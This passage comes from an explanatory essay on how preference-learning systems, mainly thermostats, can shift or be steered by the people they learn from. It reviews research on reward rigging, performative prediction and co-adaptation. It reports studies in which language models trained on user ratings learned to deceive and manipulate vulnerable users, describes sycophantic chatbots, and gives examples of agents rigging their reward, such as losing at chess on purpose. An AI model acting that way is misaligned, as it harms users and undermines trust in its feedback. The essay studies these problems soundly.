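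Here R is a reward, h is the history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history affects only the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

The main example in "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so a child who learns the banker's reward can earn 10 points from banking, while a child who learns the doctor's reward can earn only 1 from medicine. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals the view they already share, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can decide the career by choosing which parent to ask.

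A process can also be unriggable but influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing whom to ask does not change that chance. But when the parents disagree, the choice still determines the child's career.

Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than another under every reward it might learn. Suppose the child loses 2 points for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then yields 8 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under both rewards, yielding 10 points instead of 8 by the banker's reward and 1 instead of −1 by the doctor's.

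They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is not always true, and an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

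A thermostat that learns whatever temperature a resident accepts in April has a riggable learning process. It will learn 21 °C if it keeps the room at 21 °C all winter, but if it lowers the temperature slowly, it will learn a cooler temperature that costs less to provide. A thermostat that learns what the resident wanted last October has an uninfluenceable process, because nothing it does later can change what the resident wanted then. But by April the resident may have had a baby or started working from home, so the preference it learns may be out of date.

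### Which preference should count

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked how an AI system should act when it can influence what people want. They extended the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions, to let the person's reward change. Here θ is the person's current preferences, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value, under those preferences, of an action *a* that leads from state *s* to state *s′*. The resident can therefore value the same evening at 19 °C differently in November than in March.

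Suppose a resident initially gets 6 points from a week at 21 °C and 3 from a week at 19 °C, after allowing for fuel costs. Five weeks at 19 °C would change their preferences, so that they would then get 5 points from a week at 21 °C and 8 from a week at 19 °C. The controller has to choose one temperature for a 20-week winter.

| Whose preferences count | Value of 21 °C | Value of 19 °C | Better choice |
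|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's at the start | 120 | 60 | 21 °C |
| The resident's in each week | 120 | 135 | 19 °C |
| The resident's at the end | 120 | 160 | 19 °C |

Counting only the original preferences protects the resident from unwanted influence, but it also ignores changes they make for good reasons of their own. Counting the preferences they have each week gives the controller an incentive to make the resident easier to please. Counting only the final preferences strengthens that incentive, because the weeks when the resident was cold no longer count against the change.

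A more cautious controller would change the temperature only if the resident would approve both before and after their preference changes. In this case it would do nothing, because the resident prefers 21 °C before the change and 19 °C after it. That may be acceptable for heating, but the same rule could stop a tutor from teaching someone to enjoy a subject they currently find boring.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for and found that each could either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. They also showed that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when preferences can change. Some of the eight definitions may still suit a particular purpose better than others. For example, a thermostat could reasonably follow the preferences a resident had at the start of winter and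 prompt the resident to update them the next autumn. But someone has to decide which preferences count, and even a designer who wanted to penalize the changes a system causes would need to decide which changes were harmful.

### Systems that ignore the future

A system that optimizes only for the present has no incentive to change people for later benefit. The Adaptive House's lighting controller worked this way, with a discount factor of zero. In the example above, a controller that considers only the current week would compare 6 points with 3 and keep the room at 21 °C.

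Such a system can still change people by accident. In the earlier example, the resident's comfort temperature closes a tenth of its gap from the setpoint each week, and the resident overrides when the gap exceeds 1 °C. Suppose a controller chooses the lowest setpoint each week that will not cause an override, without accounting for how that setting will affect later weeks. It starts at 20 °C, and by the end of the week the resident's comfort temperature has fallen from 21 °C to 20.9 °C. The controller can then choose 19.9 °C, and 19.8 °C the week after. After 20 weeks, the resident is most comfortable at 19 °C.

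The incentive matters when changing someone's preference has an immediate downside. Suppose the thermostat could show messages praising cool bedrooms, which would annoy the resident this week but make them accept lower temperatures for the rest of the winter. The controller would have an incentive to show them only if its objective included later savings. Leaving later savings out of the objective removes that incentive, but it does not prevent gradual changes in preference that save money at every step.

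The way designers train or select a system can also bring the incentive back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. The incentive to cause this shift is hidden when a learner acts on it only after something about the training changes.

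Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma. One action gave a higher immediate reward, while the other raised the rewards available in the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always choose the first. But adding an outer process that trained several learners and copied the more successful ones could produce learners that gave up immediate reward to increase their later rewards. The outer process measured performance over a longer period, so it favoured learners that had improved their own circumstances.

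A thermostat company could do the same without meaning to. Suppose it tests ten controllers over a winter and keeps the one with the lowest fuel use and the fewest overrides. This selection would favour any controller that happened to make residents more tolerant of cool rooms, even though none of the ten optimised beyond the current week.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has a similar incentive, because it can get better ratings by influencing the people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating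 the others appropriately. An average rating or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad responses helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Because these users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can teach a model but not how much the model would change real people. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), real people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to an overly agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would reward the responses that had made people less willing to reconcile.

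OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later said that this may have weakened the signal that had been limiting such behaviour. Because it made several other changes at the same time, we can't tell from the incident how much the ratings contributed. We also can't tell whether users' own views or preferences changed. That would require following the same people over time, as with residents whose thermostats slowly lower the temperature.

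## Where mutual adaptation settles

Even if a resident's preference never changes, the resident's behaviour and the thermostat's schedule can keep changing in response to each other. They may settle, swing back and forth, or drift in one direction. Simple arithmetic shows that they can settle on a temperature the resident doesn't want, although Mozer thought a house and resident that converged were approaching an ideal arrangement.

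### A resident who overcorrects

Suppose a resident wants a temperature *c*. When the thermostat offers a setpoint *s*, the resident enters

response = *c* + *k*(*c* − *s*)

The number *k* measures how much the resident overcorrects. Someone with *k* = 0 simply enters what they want. With *k* = 0.5, a resident who wants 21 °C and finds the setpoint two degrees too low enters 22 °C. If the learner copies each response, and we call the gap between the setpoint and *c* the error, then

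new error = −*k* × old error

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint when *k* = 0.5 | 19 °C | 22 °C | 20.5 °C | 21.3 °C | 20.9 °C |
| Setpoint when *k* = 1 | 19 °C | 23 °C | 19 °C | 23 °C | 19 °C |
| Setpoint when *k* = 1.2 | 19 °C | 23.4 °C | 18.1 °C | 24.5 °C | 16.9 °C |

When *k* is below 1, the error shrinks to zero and the setpoint settles at 21 °C, so the learner ends up with the right answer. When *k* is exactly 1, the setpoint swings between the same two temperatures forever. When *k* is above 1, the error grows until the setpoint reaches the limits of the dial.

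Whether mutual adaptation settles depends on the software as well as the resident. The strategic resident who entered 26 °C to move a schedule from 18 to 20 °C was overcorrecting with *k* = 3. This works if the thermostat moves a quarter of the way to each entry. If it moves halfway, the schedule alternates between 18 and 22 °C, and if it copies each entry, the swings keep growing.

### A schedule that settles 2.5 °C too low

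Another resident also wants 21 °C but undercorrects, perhaps because the current setting seems normal or a big change seems wasteful. This resident carries over 80% of the system's error, so if the setpoint is 1 °C too low, they enter a temperature that is 0.8 °C too low. The learner then takes half a degree off each entry to save energy:

new error = 0.8 × old error − 0.5

The error stops changing when it equals −0.5 / (1 − 0.8), which is −2.5 °C. If the thermostat starts at 21 °C, the log looks like this:

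| Round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 20.5 °C | 20.1 °C | 19.3 °C | 18.8 °C | 18.5 °C |
| Resident's entry | 20.6 °C | 20.3 °C | 19.7 °C | 19.2 °C | 19.0 °C |

By the twentieth round, the resident enters about 19 °C every time and the thermostat supplies 18.5 °C. The log shows no sign of trouble, because the entries are steady and exceed the setpoint by the half degree that the designer chose to trim. A designer would conclude that the house is half a degree cooler than the resident would like, but the real gap is 2.5 °C. This resident would still choose 21 °C if they started afresh, unlike the resident who comes to like a cooler house.

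A resident who carried over the whole error would accept whatever temperature the thermostat offered, and the setpoint would fall by half a degree every round without settling. If the thermostat did not trim the setpoint, the temperature for this resident would stay where it started.

### Stable models and optimal models

Both thermostats are examples of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Organisations usually cope by repeatedly retraining the model on the new data.

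Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce when model θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which measures how badly θ fits an observation z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model:

- A *stable* model θ_S has the lowest average loss of any model on the data from D(θ_S), the data it produces itself. Retraining returns the same model.
- An *optimal* model θ_O has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Finding it requires knowing how people would react to models that nobody has tried.

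They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / L

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and γ is its minimum curvature, so when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best one. L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The condition requires that people not react too strongly to a change in the model. Without it, retraining can fail to converge.

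For a thermostat that minimises the squared difference between its setpoint and its target, γ and L are equal, so ε has to be below 1 for retraining to converge. The first resident's ε is *k*, so the limit is the same as in the table. The second resident's ε is 0.8, so retraining converges.

People's reactions can also change abruptly. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever it is forecast to be busy and fill it whenever it is forecast to be clear. Every forecast is then wrong, and a model retrained each day alternates between the two forecasts.

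Stable and optimal models can differ even when retraining works well. The following example uses the mathematics of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-tossing example. A heating system forecasts the chance that a resident will be home at six. Without the system, the resident would be home on 60% of Mondays and 40% of Fridays. But the system warms the house according to its forecast, and the resident likes coming home to warmth. For every 10 percentage points that the forecast is above or below 50%, the resident's chance of being home moves 2 points in the same direction.

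The stable forecast for Mondays is 62.5%, because the resident is home on 62.5% of Mondays when the system forecasts that. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 66.7%, although the resident is then home on only 63.3% of Mondays. This exaggerated forecast makes the resident slightly more regular and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333. A model that minimizes squared error can therefore reduce its error by changing people's behavior. Without the system, the resident would be home on 60% of Mondays, which is lower than either forecast.

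Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Mε/γ apart, where M is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound is useful to someone who wants good predictions, but it doesn't limit how far either model is from what people want. The thermostat that settles at 18.5 °C is 2.5 °C too cold, yet it is both stable and optimal by its own measure. Its setpoint is always exactly half a degree below the resident's entry, so it has no loss left to reduce.

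### What retraining can recover

The condition ε < γ / L covers only models with limited influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when the influence is strong. In the simplest version, people's behaviour depends partly on the current model and partly on a stable signal, something the model cannot affect. Retraining then gives

new prediction = (stable signal + *b* × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

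The number *b* is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty the designer puts on large predictions. The value of *b* is −*k* for the first resident and 0.8 for the second. Retraining converges when the absolute value of *b* is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make any model of this kind settle.

The penalty also changes where the setpoint settles. Suppose the overcorrecting resident has *k* = 1.2 and the thermostat measures temperatures in degrees above 18 °C. With δ = 0.5, the swings die out, but the setpoint ends at 20.4 °C because the penalty pulls it towards 18 °C.

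Using older data can reduce the swings without this side effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the thermostat example, a learner that copies the average of the last two entries settles at 21 °C for any *k* below 2.

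Hardt also proves that two consecutive updates are enough to work out the model's influence in this simple case. The second thermostat's setpoint falls by 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.32 °C. Each fall is 80% of the one before, so the carry-over is 80%. If the manufacturer assumes that the rest of each entry reflects what the resident wants, an entry of 20.6 °C at a setpoint of 20.5 °C implies a preference for 21 °C. This works only while the setpoint is moving, so the carry-over can't be worked out from the recent, steady part of the log alone. The method also fails if the resident's way of responding changes between rounds.

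Without such a calculation, retraining tends to recover the direction of the stable signal but not its size. That may be enough for a recommender system, which only has to rank items, but not for a thermostat, which has to get the temperature itself right. Hardt argues that if clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining will eventually rank items by quality.

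Even the ranking can be wrong if the model influences some answers more than others. Suppose the resident who wants 21 °C in the evening wants 19.5 °C at bedtime, and enters exactly 19.5 °C because they notice the temperature more in bed. After the half-degree trim, bedtime settles at 19 °C and the evening at 18.5 °C, so the thermostat wrongly learns that the resident likes a warmer house at bedtime than in the evening.

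*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning algorithms whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight reach performative stability however people respond. Where no single model is stable, as in the road forecast, the stable outcome must be a mixture of models. Since such an algorithm would settle however people responded, its settling is poor evidence that it suits them.

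### Experiments with people and adaptive machines

The theory predicts where people and machines could settle if people responded in a certain way. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested where they do settle. In three online experiments, each with 20 people, participants moved a cursor from side to side to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position and on a number that a machine chose and participants could not see. The machine had its own quantity to minimise, and the two sides' aims were neither the same nor opposed.

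The researchers calculated in advance where each of the machine's strategies should lead. The costs in the table follow from their formulas. A participant who controlled both numbers could have reduced their own cost to zero.

| Machine's strategy | Predicted outcome | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its number fixed | Nash equilibrium: neither side can do better by changing only its own action | 0.144 | 0.020 |
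| Adjust its number very quickly | Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium: the person chooses knowing how the machine will respond | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimate how the person responds to it, and choose the best reply | Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium: each side is right about how the other responds | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Try different ways of responding to the person, and move towards those that lower its own cost | Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium: the machine's rule makes its own favourite outcome the person's best choice | 0.096 | 0 |

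The first experiment compared seven speeds at which the machine adjusted, in 40-second trials. People's choices moved from the first outcome to the second as the machine adjusted faster. In the second experiment, the machine updated its estimate of the person ten times. The way people responded shifted significantly towards the third outcome, but their choices did not.

In the third experiment, the machine brought people to its own optimum without estimating what they wanted, and its final cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible. Participants still made the bar about as short as the machine's rule allowed, so they were choosing sensibly throughout. A heating controller could do something similar by cooling the bedroom whenever a resident turned up the living room. The resident might then sensibly stop asking for a warmer living room, and a learner that saw only the living-room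 dial would infer that they were content.

The person's cost alone would not have revealed this, because it was higher at the machine's optimum than with the fast machine, but lower than with the machine that never adapted.

A machine can also use its influence to find what the person wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), a person moved a cursor while a machine set a number, and both had the same cost function. Only the person saw the cost, shown as the size of a circle. The machine first kept its number fixed and recorded the person's best cursor position. It then made its number change with the cursor and recorded where the person moved the two together.

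Suppose both numbers should be zero, the cost is half the sum of their squares, and the machine's number is at 0.6. While the machine's number is fixed, the person's best cursor position is 0. Once the machine makes its number move with the cursor, the person can lower the cost by moving to −0.3, which brings the machine's number down to 0.3. The next round starts from 0.3 and halves the machine's error again. In experiments with 80 people in the simplest version and 20 in each of three harder ones, the machine's estimates consistently converged on the person's optimum within ten rounds.

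The tasks above used a mouse or touchscreen. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), 14 people followed a target with a cursor they controlled through electrodes on the forearm. Software called a decoder turned muscle activity into cursor movement and adapted during each five-minute trial. People followed the target less accurately and improved less when the decoder learned quickly than when it learned slowly (p < 0.001). Changing how heavily the decoder penalised its own effort also changed the users' effort, but not their accuracy. A designer who measured only accuracy would have missed this difference in effort.

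Such influence may be useful in rehabilitation. Burden, who supervised the work, suggests that a device could draw out muscle activity that people find hard to produce when instructed (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

It is less certain that the experiment measured how the users themselves adapted. The researchers estimated this by fitting a straight-line relationship between what users saw and their muscle activity. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that a changing decoder puts users in different situations, so the fitted line can change even if the user does not. Waggoner also constructs two users, one fixed and one changing, who produce identical estimates. The experiment still shows that the decoder's settings affected the whole system, but it can't establish exactly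 what the users learned.

The same problem would arise with a resident who ignores small temperature errors but fully corrects large ones. As a controller moved the house from slightly cool to very cool, a straight line fitted to each month's log would make the resident appear to grow more demanding, even though their habits had not changed.

### From a laboratory task to a home

The most transferable result is that people with the same costs settled into different behaviour when the machine used a different strategy. This doesn't seem specific to cursors. Isa (2024) found the same shift between slow and fast machines in simulations with 64 actions for one side and 128 for the other. A home has many complications that the experiments left out, but there is no reason to expect them to make residents' settled behaviour depend less on the controller.

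It is much harder to predict which outcome a particular home will reach. Isa and colleagues set their participants' cost functions, as in the driving-game experiments on training people to fit a model. They call this a key limitation, and note that when people work with robots the person's cost function is unknown, so there is no baseline to compare the result with.

Participants also saw their cost continuously and had instructions to keep it low. A resident notices discomfort only after the room has cooled, gets the fuel bill weeks later, and is usually busy with something else. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) found that even in the laboratory, the outcome could change when people saw a map of the costs near their current position instead of only the current cost.

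The difference in speed is just as large. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot that helped people move their wrists estimated each person's cost function as they worked together. For a typical participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds. The thermostat that ends up 2.5 °C too cold takes eight rounds to get within half a degree of its final setpoint. At one update a week, that takes two months, and the weather will have changed by then. According to Hardt, if a learner's influence is not too strong, its starting point would still stop affecting its behavior, and it would settle into a yearly cycle if conditions repeat every year. But few households keep the same members, jobs and heating system long enough to complete several cycles.

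Residents also have much longer to work out what the machine is doing than the participants in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, which each lasted 10 to 14 minutes. Those participants mostly took the machine's rule as given and responded to it. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its strategy, and that the machine could respond with a more sophisticated one, but they did not see this happen. Over a winter, a resident might well discover that asking for a warmer living room cools the bedroom, and start asking for something else.

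## Ways to keep an inferred preference valid

Residents who work out how a controller responds to them can also adapt to its designer's corrections, but several remedies are still worth trying. A log can change because the resident is accommodating the system, is steering it, wants something different, or is in different circumstances. Most remedies deal with only one or two of these causes.

### Marking exceptions

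When circumstances change temporarily, as when the Nest owner's pregnant daughter visited, residents need a way to tell the thermostat not to learn from their adjustments. Yang and Newman called this exception flagging. The thermostat would ignore flagged adjustments and keep learning from the rest. Yang and Newman thought this would be simple to build, but doubted that people would always know at the time which adjustments were exceptional. Someone who turns up the heating because of a sore throat can't tell whether they will be ill for a day or a fortnight. Judging afterwards might be easier, but Yang and Newman did not know when or how to ask people to do it.

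The British heating trial included something close to a field test. All three of Alan and colleagues' thermostats had a "boost" button that ran the heating continuously for an hour. In the two designs that learned, the algorithm ignored boosts so that people could use them for exceptions. Over four weeks, households pressed the button an average of 7.3 times with the direct design and 14.2 times with the indirect one, or roughly 35% and 43% of all the boosts and temperature changes they made from the main screen.

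People probably didn't mean all of these as exceptions. Households with the manual thermostat, which learned nothing, pressed the button 17.5 times. One woman with a learning thermostat said she boosted the heating when she saw the price fall to 5p. Her thermostat was supposed to learn how she traded warmth against price, so the button hid the evidence it needed. The button also couldn't mark a request for a cooler house, or one that lasted as long as a family visit.

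A resident could also use such a button to steer the learner. They might enter 18 °C to keep the schedule cheap, then boost the heating every evening to be comfortable. The algorithm would infer that they like 18 °C. A designer could count the boosts and offer to add a regular one to the schedule, but anyone who had used the button to keep the thermostat from learning would then have a reason to find another way to do so.

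### Explanations and limited attention

Yang and Newman found that people wanted to understand the Nest mainly when something had gone wrong, so they proposed "incidental intelligibility", which means explaining the system in small pieces while people use it for something else. When a resident turns the dial, for example, the screen could show that the change will repeat every weekday at six. This might help people who accommodate the system without needing to, such as a resident who overheats the living room before the nine o'clock temperature drop because they don't know they can move it.

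Alan and colleagues' learning thermostats had a page that listed each of the user's earlier inputs beside the price at the time. The researchers thought this page helped people understand what the system was learning, but both learning designs had it, so the trial can't show how much difference it made. People also liked an estimate of the month's heating cost that changed as they adjusted the settings, and they used it to try out settings before saving them.

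An explanation can also come at a bad time. In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues had 11 people try prototypes of an imaginary thermostat in a researcher's home. In one scenario, participants imagined being ill and cold when the thermostat wrongly suggested a lower temperature. If they refused, it displayed a possible reason for the mistake. Almost none of them wanted to read it, because they wanted to turn up the heating. "I don't want to debug it," one said. Some still thought the explanation made the thermostat seem more honest. These were short sessions with imagined illnesses, so they are weak evidence about life at home, but they support explaining a setting when someone changes it rather than after an error.

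Better explanations can lead people to steer the learner more. Someone who learns the quarter-way thermostat's rule can work out exactly how much to exaggerate. Their attempts to influence the thermostat become accurate, which makes their entries harder to interpret if the designer expected people to enter the temperature they want.

Yang and Newman's third proposal, "constrained engagement", was to ask people for limited but regular attention. People know things that the sensors don't detect, such as that five guests are coming to dinner, and a periodic review could also reveal a change in preference. One Nest owner saw from his energy history that his cooling was on for at least ten hours a day. After he set the thermostat one degree higher, that fell to six or seven hours. He didn't mind being less comfortable because it was his "conscious decision". A designer can trust that setting more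 than one its owner has never looked at.

The difficulty is keeping people's attention, which had mostly faded when researchers returned to the Nest households a year later. Yang and Newman expected homes to contain dozens of such systems. If 50 devices each ask one question a week, the household gets about seven a day, and people will give whichever answer makes the question go away.

### Suggesting a schedule instead of adopting it

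A thermostat can also show people what it has inferred and let them decide. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues studied ThermoCoach, which used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate when each home was empty, then emailed the household its current schedule and three alternatives. Each alternative came with a predicted saving of 5%, 7% or 10% and a note on how comfort would change. Residents could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

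The 12-week trial took place in the summer of 2014. All the homes had Nest thermostats and received monthly energy reports. One group programmed its own schedules, another used the Nest's automatic features, and a third programmed its own but also received ThermoCoach's suggestions. The third group saved 4.7% more energy than the first and 12.4% more than the second. Eight of its 13 homes adopted a new schedule. Six homes in that group had previously kept one temperature all day, and all six added periods with less cooling. None of the nine such homes in the other groups did.

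These results show that suggestions can change schedules. They are weaker evidence that asking permission helps, because ThermoCoach also built its schedules differently from the Nest. A fair test would give two groups the same schedules and ask only one group to approve them.

Suggestions leave the decision to residents, so a system can't gradually change the schedule without anyone's agreement. They also give people less reason to steer the system, since anyone who dislikes a schedule can edit it. Some residents declined or edited the suggestions for reasons the sensors had missed, such as rabbits, a fish tank and hot flushes at night.

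People can approve a schedule without knowing what is in it. One woman accepted a suggestion that let the house reach 83 °F (about 28 °C). She kept turning the temperature down without thinking to check the schedule, and discovered the setting only at the final interview. In another home, the chosen schedule never took effect because of a technical error, and the residents didn't notice. A designer who treated either approval as a lasting preference would have been wrong. The woman suggested that the system send a new recommendation when someone keeps overriding the old one.

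People also adapt to how a system presents the choices. Three of Huang and colleagues' participants objected to a menu that contrasted "energy saving" with "comfortable", and one pointed out that a cooler room was comfortable with a blanket. When they imagined planning a week's heating, most of the study's participants preferred the thermostat to activate an energy-saving schedule without asking, provided they could easily change it.

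### Giving people no reason to steer

Cen and colleagues approached steering by defining what would make an algorithm trustworthy. It has to meet two conditions:

payoff from the best strategic behaviour ≤ payoff from naive behaviour

payoff from naive behaviour ≥ κ

Each payoff is the user's long-run average in the worst case, and κ (kappa) is a guaranteed minimum. The first condition means that people gain nothing by trying to influence the algorithm. This isn't enough alone. A thermostat fixed at 12 °C would meet the condition, because nobody could improve the result by exaggerating, but most people would be cold. The second condition rules this out if κ is high enough.

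The quarter-way thermostat shows a limit of this definition. It is trustworthy for someone who lives alone and always wants 20 °C, since honest entries eventually bring the schedule to that temperature. But the definition doesn't account for the cold evenings before then, which are the reason to exaggerate. It also doesn't account for people's perceptions. A resident who wrongly believes that the thermostat doesn't respond to small requests will still exaggerate.

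Cen and colleagues recommend two ways to make algorithms more trustworthy. The first is to offer several algorithms and let people switch between them, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. A thermostat could have separate settings for ordinary weeks, guests and illness, which would deal with changed circumstances as well as people trying to steer the system. The second is to let people give feedback with little effort, and to act on it. Repeated reports of bad results from one person show that none of the platform's user models fits them.

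Both ideas are sensible, but Cen and colleagues tested neither. They argue that people do at least as well with several algorithms as with one, but this is true only if choosing is easy and people remember to switch back. A resident could also leave the thermostat on its guest setting all winter to keep it from learning, much as some people use private browsing.

When several people share a system, removing the reason to exaggerate can make the result worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who compare an AI system's outputs and want to influence how it will behave. A method is strategyproof if nobody can expect a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. The paper shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic person can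 make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that person, cares about.

Strategyproof methods also have a serious drawback. With *k* people, no such method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable total benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule in this setting must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person can be terrible for everyone else, and choosing between two fixed options fails if nobody likes either of them.

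Temperature is an easier case because people generally like a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose three residents want 19, 20 and 23 °C. If the thermostat uses the average of their entries, honest answers give 20.7 °C, but the first resident can bring it down to 19 °C by entering 14 °C. If it uses the median, the setting is 20 °C whether the first resident enters 19 or 14 °C, so they have no reason to exaggerate. If discomfort grows with the square of the gap between the setting and each resident's favourite, the total is 10 at the median and 8.7 at the average of the honest answers, about 15% more discomfort with the median.

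With only two partners, there is no middle entry. The designer could add a fixed entry of 20 °C, which would give partners who want 19 and 21 °C no reason to exaggerate, but then the designer would have chosen their temperature. In the household of three, the resident who wants 23 °C could register a second phone and enter 23 °C twice, raising the median to 21.5 °C.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also uses a median. It estimates each person's reward, takes the median for each feature of the outcome, and chooses cautiously to allow for error in the estimates. The method is only approximately strategyproof, so people may still gain by lying, though they gain less as they answer more questions. Its guarantees assume that the system can adjust each feature independently. Part of the possible loss in quality shrinks only as more people take part, so the guarantee is weak for a household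 of two or three. Other researchers have proposed paying people for truthful feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is often impractical.

### Penalising changes that the system causes

None of these incentives for honesty deals with a system that changes what people honestly want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such changes before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on past interactions to estimate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, then compared this with a baseline they considered safe. The penalty is

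Σ (value of each choice under the predicted preferences − its value under the baseline preferences)

The sum runs over time. A recommender gets a large penalty if people end up choosing things they would not have valued without its influence.

In tests with simulated users, the learned model predicted preference changes almost as well as a model given the true rules. On the researchers' measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that optimized only for the present, which scored 40% worse than one with the penalty. The recommender with the penalty scored better partly because the researchers trained it to do well on that measure. The simulations don't show how real people's preferences would change.

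The choice of baseline can change which temperature the controller chooses. The resident in the earlier example values a week at 19 °C at 3 points, but at 8 points after five weeks of cool rooms. Over a 20-week winter, 19 °C is worth 135 points and 21 °C is worth 120. If the baseline is the resident's original preference, the penalty is 5 points for each of the last 15 weeks. This reduces the value of 19 °C to 60 points, so the controller chooses 21 °C. If the resident would have come to like cool rooms just as much anyway, a baseline that includes this change removes the penalty, and the controller chooses 19 °C.

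Since people also change for their own reasons, Carroll and colleagues considered a baseline of "natural" changes, which they approximated by imagining a recommender that shows items at random. An equivalent for heating is hard to find because residents may get used to whatever temperature their house has. Both baselines can also penalise harmless changes. For example, someone who wants help getting used to a cooler house might have to claim to like 19 °C from the start, and the system would then use that false entry as the baseline.

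### AI assistants that remember their users

AI assistants that remember earlier conversations also have to decide when a preference is out of date or does not apply. *MemSyco-Bench* tests, among other things, whether an assistant follows a newer preference instead of an outdated one. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, found that language models had difficulty with preferences that changed and with information that users had only implied.

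*PairPref* (2026) tests cases where a preference is current but wrong for the task. For example, someone who asks for short answers at work may want a long one about a medical diagnosis. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models. Systems that searched their memory rarely supplied the relevant preference when the assistant had to act. Keeping preferences in a file helped the assistant select the right one, but the assistant then applied preferences where they didn't belong, so fixing forgetting can make this second error worse.

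*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asks users to judge responses that use memory in different ways, then trains a reward model on their judgements to predict whether and how memory should affect an answer. This could help when preferences or circumstances change, but people who know that their judgements train the assistant may also use them to steer it.

Tests with scripted preference changes can measure whether an assistant notices a change, but not whether the assistant caused it. The histories in *Why Bother Me Again?* have this limit because their preference changes are fixed, even though they include live sessions.

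### A test plan for one thermostat

Simulated homes can leave out the same problem. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) tested a heating and cooling controller with a simulated occupant who always wanted 22 °C. The occupant was more likely to override the controller the further the room was from that temperature, and the controller received a small reward whenever someone was home and did not object. The occupant never changed their mind or tried to teach the controller, so the simulation could not test how the controller would handle either.

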